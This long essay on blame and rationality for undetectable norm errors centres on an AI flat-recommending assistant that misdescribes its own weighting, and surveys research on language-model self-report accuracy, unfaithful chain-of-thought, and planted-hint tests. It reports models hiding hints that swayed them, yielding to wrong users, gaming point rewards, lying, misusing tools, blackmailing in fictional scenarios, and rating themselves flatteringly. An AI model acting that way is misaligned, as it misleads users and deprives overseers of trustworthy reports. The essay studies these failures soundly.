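# Whether agents can be faulted for errors about norms they cannot detect

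## What kind of error and what kind of fault are in question

A norm is a standard for what an agent ought to, or may, do or believe in given conditions. Agents often break norms, sometimes without being able to tell. They can also be wrong about which rule governs their own decisions. Ethics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) both ask whether such errors are faults, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent who makes them is irrational, blameworthy, both or neither. The question now has practical importance because large language models often give fluent but false answers when people ask them to explain their choices.

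Suppose an assistant built on a language model recommends flats to clients who want quiet above all. When a client asks how it chooses, it says that it puts quiet first and daylight second. But given a quiet, dim flat and a bright one over a bus stop, it tends to recommend the bright one. The assistant is not lying, because nothing available to it contradicts its answer. It keeps no record of earlier recommendations and cannot inspect the numbers inside its network that produce them. No single recommendation reveals the error either, since any two flats also differ in rent, size and distance from the station, and the assistant might have chosen the bright flat for those reasons.

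The example adapts an experiment from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which trained two OpenAI models from 2024 to choose between condos, loans, holidays and so on according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters against quiet surroundings. When asked to report those preferences, the models gave answers that only partly matched their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found a similar gap without implanting any preferences. A statistical model fitted to a language model's earlier choices predicted its new ones about 80% of the time, but the statistical model and the language model agreed on which attribute mattered most only about 61% of the time. Real models therefore describe themselves better than the flat-picking assistant does, but still inaccurately enough that the example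 is not far-fetched.

Freedman and Toni start from the superficialist view of belief, on which to have a belief is to show a stable pattern in words and actions, whatever mechanism produces it. On that view, an agent that says it favours quiet but whose choices favour daylight is an awkward case, and perhaps only half believes what it says about itself. The flat case avoids this problem by stipulating that the assistant sincerely believes that it puts quiet first.

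### Three rules and three errors

The norm in this case is that the assistant ought to give quiet more weight than daylight, because the clients asked for that. The actual rule describes how the assistant's recommendations depend on what it reads about the flats, and this rule gives daylight more weight. The stated rule is the one the assistant says it follows, which puts quiet first.

*The Fragile Estate* (Srinivasan 2013) gives norms a form that makes them easy to distinguish from actual rules. A norm joins a normative state (one ought to do something, or one may) to a triggering condition, the circumstance in which that state holds. The assistant's norm would be that one ought to recommend a flat if and only if it comes out best when quiet counts for more than daylight. Its actual rule also has a condition, but no "ought": the assistant recommends a flat if and only if it comes out best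 when daylight counts for more than quiet.

Plunkett and colleagues measured the same three things separately, as numbers. Target weights were those they wanted a model to use, learned weights were those they estimated from its choices, and reported weights were those it gave when asked. The target weights are a norm only in a thin sense, since the experimenters drew them at random and nobody lost anything when a model missed them. Even so, the target and learned weights are easy to conflate. When the team later trained the models to describe themselves better, it deliberately used the target weights as the correct answers instead of the learned ones. This was harmless because the two were close together. In the flat case they are far apart, and an assistant that had learned to recite the target weights would be stating the norm while misdescribing itself.

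An agent can make three kinds of error involving these three rules. It breaks a norm when what it does doesn't match the norm. It is ignorant of a norm when it doesn't know what the norm requires. It misdescribes its own rule when the rule it states is not the one it follows. The assistant breaks a norm and misdescribes its rule, but it is not ignorant of the norm, because it knows that these clients want quiet first.

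Small changes to the case show that the errors can occur separately. Suppose the client has no preference and leaves the weighting to the assistant. Then there is no norm about the weighting for the assistant to break or be ignorant of, but if it puts daylight first, "I put quiet first" is still false. Or suppose the assistant misreads the brief as a request for daylight, puts daylight first and says so. Then its self-report (its statement about its own states, reasons or behaviour) is accurate, but it is ignorant of what the client asked for.

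An agent can also know a norm, state it correctly and still break it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) documents this in a poker-playing agent. In one hand, the agent restated its rule, which was to raise whenever its equity (its estimated share of the pot) exceeded the pot odds (the price of staying in) by more than 0.05. Its own figures were 0.42 and 0.167, so the rule required a raise, but the agent called, citing "marginal strength". Of 218 such misapplications, 99.5% erred on the side of caution. This consistency suggests that the agent's actual rule differed from the one it kept restating, and in this respect it resembles the flat-picking assistant. But the poker agent's output contains both the mistake and the premises that refute it, so any reader, including the agent, can find the error, whereas the flat-picking assistant has no comparable record to read.

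Misdescribing one's own rule is a factual mistake. A stranger with a log of a few hundred recommendations could check the assistant's claim "I put quiet first" without holding any view about what the clients deserve, but no such log could settle the claim "I ought to put quiet first". The assistant is wrong about the first claim and right about the second, so its false self-description does not by itself show that it has a false belief about what it ought to do.

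The assistant presumably also has a false belief about what it ought to do, since it believes it ought to recommend the bright flat it has just recommended. But that belief rests on a factual error about its own weighting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes factual ignorance, where someone fails to see that an act is wrong only because they lack some non-normative fact, from moral ignorance, where they lack a moral truth. Its example of factual ignorance is a pilot who starts take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. The pilot has no mistaken views about aviation safety. The assistant is in the same position, because correcting its belief about its own weighting would remove the support for its false belief about this flat. To conclude that it is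 also mistaken about the norm, a judge would need separate evidence, such as its answer when asked which weighting the clients are owed.

The false self-report may also break a norm against asserting falsehoods, if there is one, as some philosophers think. The assistant would then have broken one norm about flats and another about assertion, while still holding no false belief about what either requires.

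### Four verdicts that pass for one

"The assistant is at fault" could mean that it broke a norm, that it was irrational, that it is to blame, or that it is unreliable. Srinivasan treats the first and third as perspectives on the same act. The normativity perspective concerns whether the agent conformed to the norm, and the culpability perspective concerns whether it is blameworthy. Whether the agent was irrational depends on how well it handled the information and apparent reasons it had. Reliability is a property of a process rather than a single act, and it depends on how often the process gets things right over a run of cases.

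Each verdict can hold while the other three fail. To take the broken norm first, suppose we repair the assistant so that it gives quiet top priority, and it then recommends a flat because of a noise survey that the landlord forged. The client ends up living above a nightclub. The assistant broke the norm, because it ought to have recommended a quieter flat, but it weighed its evidence properly, it is not to blame for the forgery, and its record over thousands of clients is excellent.

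For unreliability, go back to the unrepaired assistant and give it a client for whom the brightest flat on the list happens also to be the quietest. The recommendation complies with the norm. Nothing in the assistant's information told against it, and nobody would blame it for recommending the right flat. The process behind the recommendation is still a bad one for clients who want quiet, and the next list on which quiet and daylight conflict will show it. (An unreliable process can be a very regular one. Freedman and Toni could predict their models' choices well, and a predictable preference for daylight is no use to someone who wants to sleep.)

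Showing irrationality without the other faults takes a more contrived example. Suppose a momentary malfunction that the repaired assistant did not cause leads it, once in ten thousand cases, to ignore the decibel readings and judge a flat quiet because the street is called Garden Lane. By luck, the flat is quiet. The client's norm is satisfied, the assistant's record is almost unaffected, and no one is to blame, but the inference was terrible. It broke norms of reasoning but not the norm about flats, so anyone who alleges norm-breaking has to say which norm was broken.

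Blame without the other kinds of fault is the hardest to illustrate, partly because it is unclear whether software can be to blame for anything, so this example replaces the assistant with a human letting agent. She has a sound record, but now she means to steer a client into a noisy flat that pays a higher commission. The listings have been switched, so she recommends the quiet flat by mistake. No client has got the wrong flat, and she reasoned well given her aim, but many people would still blame her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions views on which people are blameworthy for doing what they believe is wrong, even when that belief is mistaken. Philosophers who consider it irrational to act against one's moral judgement will say that she is both irrational and blameworthy.

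In the original case, the assistant clearly broke the clients' norm, and it is clearly unreliable, both at picking quiet flats and as a source of information about itself. Whether it was also irrational, and whether it makes sense to blame it, depends on what one thinks an agent must be able to know about itself before a standard can count against it.

### Internalism and externalism

Much of the argument about that draws on a dispute over justified belief. Access internalism holds that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can become aware of, typically by reflection or introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* states the general internalist claim that if two thinkers are alike internally, the same things are justified for them. A twin of the assistant might have the same instructions,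 the same stored self-description and the same impression of how it chooses, but make recommendations that really do put quiet first. For an access internalist, the twin and the original are equally justified in believing "I put quiet first", or equally unjustified, because neither can detect the one difference between them. The numbers that produce the recommendations count as external in this sense, even though they are inside the system. As the entry points out, epistemologists also treat a person's blood chemistry as external, because reflection cannot reveal it even though it is inside the body. A neighbouring view, mentalism, says that justification depends on the thinker's mental life, whether or not the thinker has access to all of it. A mentalist would first have to decide whether the assistant's hidden weighting is part of its mental life.

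Externalism about justification is the denial of internalism. It allows justification to depend on facts that the believer cannot become aware of, usually the reliability of the process that produced the belief. Srinivasan's sample reliabilist norm permits a belief if and only if a reliable mechanism would produce it. By that norm, the twin's belief about itself may well be justified while the assistant's is not, although neither can tell which of the two it is. In the best-known test case, Laurence BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power and finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it plain that Norman's belief is unjustified, and he used the case against externalists. Some externalists accept that Norman is justified. Others add an internal condition that he fails, which is consistent with externalism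 because externalism is only the view that internal conditions do not fully determine whether a belief is justified.

The terms "internalism" and "externalism" also appear in other disputes, and *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) gives a definition that covers many of them. An internalist about a condition holds that whoever satisfies it has access to the fact that they satisfy it, and an externalist about that condition denies this. Internalisms therefore differ in the condition and the kind of access they concern. Writers on moral responsibility use the term differently. Culpability internalism is the view that an agent is directly to blame for an act only if, at the time, the agent had some belief about the act's badness or about the features that make it bad. Someone can accept this view and be an externalist about justified belief.

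Normative externalism is a different thesis, and it does not fit Gallow's formula well because it is about whose principles count, not about access. In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) argues that what matters in ethics and epistemology is living up to the correct principles, not one's own. An agent can be answerable to a standard that it rejects, or "even that they could not be reasonably expected to endorse", a phrase Russell (2020) quotes from the book in a review also titled *Normative Externalism*. Suppose the assistant sincerely held that clients ought to have daylight first, whatever they ask for. A normative externalist would still judge it by the correct principle and give it no credit for sticking to its own.

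This is compatible with internalism about evidence. For Weatherson, a rational belief is one that responds to the evidence as the correct rules require or permit. As Russell notes, that leaves open what the evidence consists of. It could consist entirely of the agent's own mental states, such as its beliefs, its sensations and how things seem to it. (Weatherson does not think that evidence is internal, but that is a separate claim.) So one can hold that the assistant's evidence about itself is limited to its own states, and also that the correct rules for weighing that evidence determine what it is rational for the assistant to believe, whichever rules it accepts. This is harder to reconcile with a more demanding internalism, on which a thinker must also be able to tell by reflection whether its grounds are good enough. It is hard to see how a thinker could always do that if the correct standards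 might be ones it could not reasonably be expected to accept.

The flat case also differs from those that normative externalists usually discuss. Their stock examples are people with terrible principles, like Robespierre, whereas the assistant has a fine principle but wrongly thinks it lives up to it. Weatherson touches on this problem in his book when he observes that it can be hard to know which act or belief complies with one's own principles, and asks whether someone in that position should do what they think their principles require or what those principles really require.

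### The order of the questions

A judge of the flat case has to begin with the log of recommendations, because no one can show that the assistant's stated rule is false without working out the rule it actually followed. The judge then has to establish whether and how the assistant could have found this out, since an assistant that could have asked for its own log is in a different position from one that could not. The next questions are whether the clients' norm applies to an agent that cannot tell whether it complies, and whether the assistant's mistake about itself was irrational. Internalists and externalists can agree on all the earlier facts and still disagree about these questions. The judge has to answer them before considering blame, because an excuse removes or lessens blame for breaking a norm and has no role where no norm applied. The assistant's confidence also matters, as "I'm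 fairly confident that I put quiet first" is a smaller error than "I always put quiet first". Finally, the judge can ask what to change, which is the recommendations for clients who want quiet, but only what the assistant says about itself for a client who never minded either way.

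## Showing that an agent's account of its own rule is false

The judge uses the assistant's logged choices between pairs of flats to estimate how much weight the assistant gave each attribute. The judge then asks the assistant for its weights in a separate conversation and compares the two sets of numbers.

The estimate comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options. For each pair, the judge records how far flat A exceeds flat B in light and in quiet, with both attributes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method assumes that the probability of a recommendation for A depends on the weighted sum of those two differences:

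P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_light × d_light + w_quiet × d_quiet))

A sum of zero means even odds, and the larger the sum, the more likely the assistant is to recommend A. Software then finds the weights that best fit the recorded choices. Suppose they are 6 for light and 2 for quiet. Only their ratio determines which flat scores higher, so the judge can multiply both by ten, giving 60 and 20, to match the scale of the assistant's own answer of 20 for light and 60 for quiet. Suppose also that flat A has light 0.9 and quiet 0.2, and flat B has light 0.3 and quiet 0.9.

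| | Score of flat A | Score of flat B | Better flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rule (light 60, quiet 20) | 54 + 4 = 58 | 18 + 18 = 36 | A |
| Stated rule (light 20, quiet 60) | 18 + 12 = 30 | 6 + 54 = 60 | B |

The actual rule's 22-point gap is 2.2 on the original scale, which the formula converts to a 90% chance that the assistant recommends A. An assistant that followed its stated rule would nearly always recommend B.

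Many pairs would not expose the error. If one flat is both brighter and quieter, both rules favour it. If one is brighter and the other quieter, the rules disagree only when the advantage in quiet is between a third of the advantage in light and three times that advantage. Here the advantages are 0.7 and 0.6, well inside that range. A log full of pairs on which the rules agree could make the assistant's self-description look accurate, so a judge who can choose the pairs should choose ones on which the rules disagree.

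Asking the assistant about its weights in a separate conversation also matters. If it could see its earlier recommendations, it could infer its weights from them as any outsider could, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had any other knowledge of them. If it stated its weights first in the same conversation, it might then make recommendations to match them.

### How well language models report their weights

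Plunkett and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after training them to have preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed on five attributes, and the team gave each chooser a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The team trained the models on 50 choices by each chooser, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights.

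The team then had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser, each in a separate context, and estimated the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the random targets at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so the training had largely worked. Next, the team showed the models more pairs and asked them to rate how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without announcing a decision. Averaged over ten such answers per chooser, these stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

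Common sense cannot explain that result. When the team put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences, their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only .10 and −.01. The trained models' reports therefore contained some information about their new preferences. But a correlation of .54 means that GPT-4o's reports accounted for only 29% of the variation in the weights it was using. A judge would have to check self-descriptions like these attribute by attribute rather than call them simply true or false.

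In a second experiment, the team trained the models on correct reports for half the choosers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about .80.

A third experiment tested whether the improvement carried over to preferences that the team had not instilled. The models used their existing assumptions to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, deciding for instance which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports about the original choosers raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini, which shows that the benefit of training was not confined to the instilled weights. But these preferences are easier to guess than random ones, because a model that assumes most people like big condos can use that assumption both to choose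 and to describe its choices. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the earlier ones. All the tasks involved weighing attributes, and the team did not test other kinds of self-description. It also did not establish whether the models were introspecting, which takes a different kind of test.

Freedman and Toni asked their models only for the single attribute that mattered most. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, each graded low, medium or high on four attributes. Every pair involved a real trade-off. The researchers used regression to fit weights to the choices on 400 problems and tested them on another 100. To find which attribute drove a choice, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute, then took the attribute whose product most supported the choice the regression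 predicted.

The fitted weights succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The named attribute matched the regression's 61% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy. Settings with more reasoning before the answer improved the match in all three subjects for three of the four model families, but worsened it in all three for Ministral, the fourth. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models almost never named symmetry, so they were not naming attributes at random.

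Some of the mismatches are hardly errors. If safety contributes slightly more to a choice than efficacy, a model that names efficacy is nearly right. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the models named a different attribute from the regression 42.0% of the time. In the quarter where the contributions were furthest apart, they did so 11.0% of the time, and those mismatches are clearer errors.

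Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases in which the model named a different attribute from the one the regression identified, and removed one attribute at a time from the options. Removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0%. This is better evidence than a mismatch alone because it does not depend on trusting the regression. It also shows that the named attribute often mattered, though less than the model's answer implied.

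Other self-reports are much less accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations and asked how they would behave. Their answers correlated with their behaviour at only .04, and they understated how often they would behave harmfully. A forced choice between two situations raised the correlation to .22, but questions about AI assistants in general reached .16, which suggests that the models' accuracy came mostly from knowledge of assistants as a class. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at only .12 with how many words they wrote, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −.23 to .47. The subject matter probably explains part of the contrast with Plunkett and colleagues' results, since models aren't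 trained to deny preferences such as a liking for low ceilings.

### Stockings, sums and planted hints

People misdescribe their own choices as well. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by consulting shared theories about what makes someone like a stocking, such as its knit or sheerness, rather than by remembering how they chose.

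*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who use the stocking case to discredit introspection have not identified what introspection is supposed to be about. The objection has some merit, because a shopper who says she was attending to the sheerness of the fabric may be reporting her thoughts correctly. But if she says she picked that pair because of its sheerness, she is making a claim about what her choice depended on, and that claim is false because the pairs did not differ in sheerness. The flat-picking assistant's "I put quiet first" is also a claim about what a choice depended on.

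In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a similar gap when they traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition that way from text that people wrote.

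Evidence from inside a network can also be wrong, so researchers check it by intervening. When a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it appeared to represent Texas internally as a step toward answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use this example as a benchmark for a newer tool that turns a model's internal states into English. One network describes a state, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. If the rebuild succeeds, the description contains enough information to identify the state, but it could still be wrong about what the state does. A judge who reads such a description of the assistant's weighting therefore still doesn't have the actual rule, only a second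 account that needs checking.

Planted hints allow a simpler test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The figures depend on the test, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

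Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Some newer models disclose most of the hints that sway them, while others do no better than DeepSeek-R1 did in the earlier study. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read. These rates are rough, since three scoring methods that Young had previously applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

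A trace that works through the chemistry and never mentions the expert is incomplete, but it misdescribes the model's rule only if it presents the chemistry as the whole reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions, where researchers had not planted a hint. One sign was that a model switched its line of argument to defend the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason did better there too, but still reasoned unfaithfully at times.

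### How the comparison can mislead

If a judge's log contains only 50 recommendations, the estimated weights will be partly noise, so even an assistant that described itself perfectly would seem slightly wrong. If random error makes up a fifth of the variation in the estimates, perfect reports would correlate with them at most at about .89, the square root of .8.

Noise of this kind cannot explain away Plunkett and colleagues' result. Their estimated weights for GPT-4o correlated at .84 with the random targets, which could not have happened if the estimates had been very noisy. Even if noise were the only reason this correlation fell below 1, correcting for it would raise the correlation between reported and actual weights only from .54 to about .64 (.54 divided by .84).

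More data will not help if the flats are badly chosen. In a city where the bright flats all face main roads, light and noise rise together, so the judge cannot tell from real listings how much weight each carries. The judge would have to invent pairs in which they vary independently. The regression can also leave out something that matters, as a study of stockings would if it recorded knit and sheerness but not position. Freedman and Toni guarded against position effects by presenting every pair in both orders. They also tried two other statistical models, and the match with the attribute the language models named stayed between 60% and 61%.

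The judge and the assistant may also mean different things by "quiet". If the judge uses decibel readings and the assistant responds to words like "peaceful" in the listing, the assistant could be giving great weight to quiet as it understands it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people's stated priorities relate to the AI responses they reward, explains how to distinguish this problem from a lack of self-knowledge. If the mismatch comes from measurement, agreement between stated and estimated priorities should improve as the measures get closer to how people perceive the attributes. If people lack insight into themselves, agreement should stay weak even with good measures and reliable estimates of each person's weights.

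The same study also covers the possibility that the weights change with the request. Suppose the assistant puts quiet first for families and light first for students. If most of the clients in the log are students, the assistant will seem on average to put light first, and its claim to put quiet first will look false. But if a parent asked what it puts first, the claim was true of the recommendations that parent would get. A judge who suspects this should estimate the weights separately for each kind of client and ask the assistant about each kind.

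Language models do vary in this way. Freedman and Toni presented each test problem in four versions that differed only in the order of the attributes and which option came first, and sampled each version three times. Two responses to the same problem agreed on the choice 73.3% of the time and on the most important attribute 62.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement is random variation between samples, but it still means that a model may have no single fixed rule for its report to match. Plunkett and colleagues limited this problem by wording the choice and report tasks almost identically, so that a model reported its weights for the same kind of pair, and with the same character in mind, as when it chose.

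### When a report counts as a belief

A judge who has dealt with all of this can show that "I put quiet first" is false, but not that the assistant believes it. The sentence might come from its instructions, or from a habit of saying what assistants usually say. A judge could test whether a person holds a stated opinion by offering a bet or paying for accurate forecasts. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that this works for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They propose looking inside the network for a representation that marks sentences as true or false, and set four conditions for treating it as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

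**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong could not do that. But accuracy is not enough, because many other properties, such as being widely accepted, coincide with truth on a list of settled facts. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes, small programs that read a model's internal states, which had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

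**Coherence** rules out some of these impostors. The representation should give the same verdict on "quiet counts for more than light" and "light counts for less than quiet", and the opposite verdict on the negation of either. It should also give consistent verdicts on combinations of sentences. A judge can test this without knowing the assistant's weights, since the two claims are either both true or both false whatever the weights are. But a representation of what most people believe could also be coherent.

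**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. This matters for self-reports because a judge would naturally develop the method on facts about cities and animals and then apply it to "I put quiet first". The result means little unless the network represents truth about itself the same way it represents truth about Paris. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that current models don't meet this condition, since the internal marker of truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They expect that better methods of reading networks may make the condition easier to meet.

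**Use** requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output, as a person draws on a belief when speaking or acting. Researchers can test this by changing the marker from true to false and checking whether the model's answers change accordingly. If they changed the assistant's marker for "I put quiet first" and the assistant kept giving clients the same answer, that would be evidence that the answer did not come from a belief.

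The accuracy condition does not rule out the flat case, even though the assistant's belief about itself is false, because the condition applies only to a suitable set of test questions. A judge who has a reliable method for reading the model's true beliefs can use it to find the false ones too. The use condition is harder to apply, because the assistant's supposed belief that it puts quiet first guides what it tells clients but not which flats it recommends, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not say how much of a model's behaviour a belief has to guide. Freedman and Toni, whose models show the same split between choice and report, concede that their evidence falls short of these standards.

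If the assistant's report does not meet the conditions for expressing a belief, the judge can still say that the stated rule is false and that it misled clients who relied on it. But the judge can no longer say that the assistant is mistaken about itself, so there is no mistaken belief to assess as rational or irrational.

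## Finding out whether the agent could have detected the error

Suppose the assistant does believe that it puts quiet first. The judge now has to find out whether it could have detected its error. An error is detectable if the agent could discover it with the information and abilities it has, and a judge who calls an error detectable should say how the agent could have discovered it. Abilities that the agent might have gained from further training don't count. Similarly, a tourist who could have learned Finnish last year, but didn't, couldn't read a warning sign in Finnish yesterday.

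### Contained, used and available information

A system contains information if someone with the right instruments could read it from the system's internal states. The system uses the information if its decisions would change when the information changed. The information is available to its self-reports if its answers about itself would change too. The assistant's network contains its preference for daylight and uses it in its recommendations, but the preference has no effect on what the assistant tells clients about itself. The network may also contain information it doesn't use, such as a flat's postcode that a researcher could read from the internal states even though a different postcode would never change a recommendation.

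In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) measured a gap of this kind, though for factual answers rather than preferences. They had four small models answer questions, marked the answers right or wrong, and trained a simple classifier to predict the marks from the models' internal states. It worked best on states recorded at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7B-Instruct, the classifier scored 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of rating a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.66, or 0.74 in a version that focused on the exact answer. On a test of how models interpret pronouns, the classifier scored 0.92, while the exact-answer version of asking scored only 0.40,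 worse than guessing.

The experiment shows that someone with instruments and an answer key could have found the model's errors. It doesn't show that the model could have found them, or that it knew which of its answers were wrong. The classifier learned from marked answers, and the model had no answer key. The classifier also didn't carry over to tasks that called for different skills, so it hadn't found a general marker of truth that the model could have consulted.

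An agent can also learn about itself as an outsider would, as the assistant could if someone gave it its log. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is about the person's own body, but anyone else in the room could have made it. An assistant without a log could try to make one by inventing forty pairs of flats, choosing from each pair and reading back its choices. It would still be learning from a record, even though it produced the record itself.

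### What a claim of self-knowledge has to beat

Privileged access is a way of knowing about oneself that gives an advantage over an outside observer with the same public evidence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. Under the strict definition they propose for language models, a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can access the fact because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it.

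By that definition the assistant could never have privileged access to its own weighting, because a judge with enough recommendations can always work it out. Song and colleagues' standard suits the flat case better. They count a process as introspection if it is more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. An assistant would meet this standard if it could state its weights in one short answer when an outsider needed several hundred recommendations to estimate them.

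An experiment by Song and colleagues shows how a promising self-report can fail. Earlier researchers had reported a model that seemed to identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it had just written. Song and colleagues repeated the task with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models that saw the same request and sentence guessed the temperature as well as the model that had written it, and none of the models did better than chance.

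A fair comparison requires more than equal information and equal cost. If the assistant correctly says that it favours daylight, it might be relying on the fact that most AI assistants do. A judge can check by asking it what AI assistants in general favour, and by asking other models about themselves. If those answers describe this assistant just as well, its own answer is no evidence of self-knowledge. The judge also has to allow for noise in the measured behaviour, as with the estimated weights. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach despite the noise, and a low correlation counts against a model only if the ceiling is well above it.

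### How much of a self-description is about the self

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar combined most of these controls in *Strangers to Themselves*, the September 2026 study in which models' plain self-reports correlated with their behaviour at only .04. They tested six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, running each of those three both without reasoning and with a little, for twelve entries in total. Nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to users who are wrong, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's customer service rules, handing customers over to human staff, and acts such as blackmail in fictional workplaces.

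Each evaluation had several conditions. In the evaluation of whether models give in to users, the conditions were academic subjects, and a model's rate for each subject was how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The researchers also varied what a model saw and whom the question was about.

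| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +.04 | +.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +.19 | +.28 when a separate model read the same history |
| The exact test items | +.24 | +.28 when asked about AI agents in general; +.35 from other models' answers about themselves |

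Showing the models the exact items helped, but asking each model about itself did not. The difference between .24 and .28 is within the margin of error, so the general question did about as well as the personal one. When the researchers compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched the model's own behaviour at .27 and other models' behaviour at .25. Even when shown the items, the models achieved less than a third of what the noise ceilings allowed.

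These figures would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. To check, the researchers estimated how much of each model's behaviour the average behaviour of the other models left unexplained:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were .6 and c were .9, the model-specific share would be 1 − .44, or 56%. The estimates ran from about 4% for factual accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for the airline evaluations. A model's failure to predict its own factual accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about its self-knowledge. The airline results are also hard to interpret, because the models saw only the opening of a long conversation and had to forecast the rest. Demographic bias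 is the cleanest case because it had one of the largest model-specific shares and needed only a yes-or-no decision. With the items in view, the personal and general questions both reached .26.

There is slight evidence of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, the models' predictions about themselves from the exact test items still correlated at .12 with what was left, mostly because of demographic bias and giving in to users. But this could also come from a skill at reading test items that the other models happened to lack. Plain self-reports added nothing detectable. Larger models' self-reports were no better than smaller models', although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

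The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking a model about itself raised the prediction.

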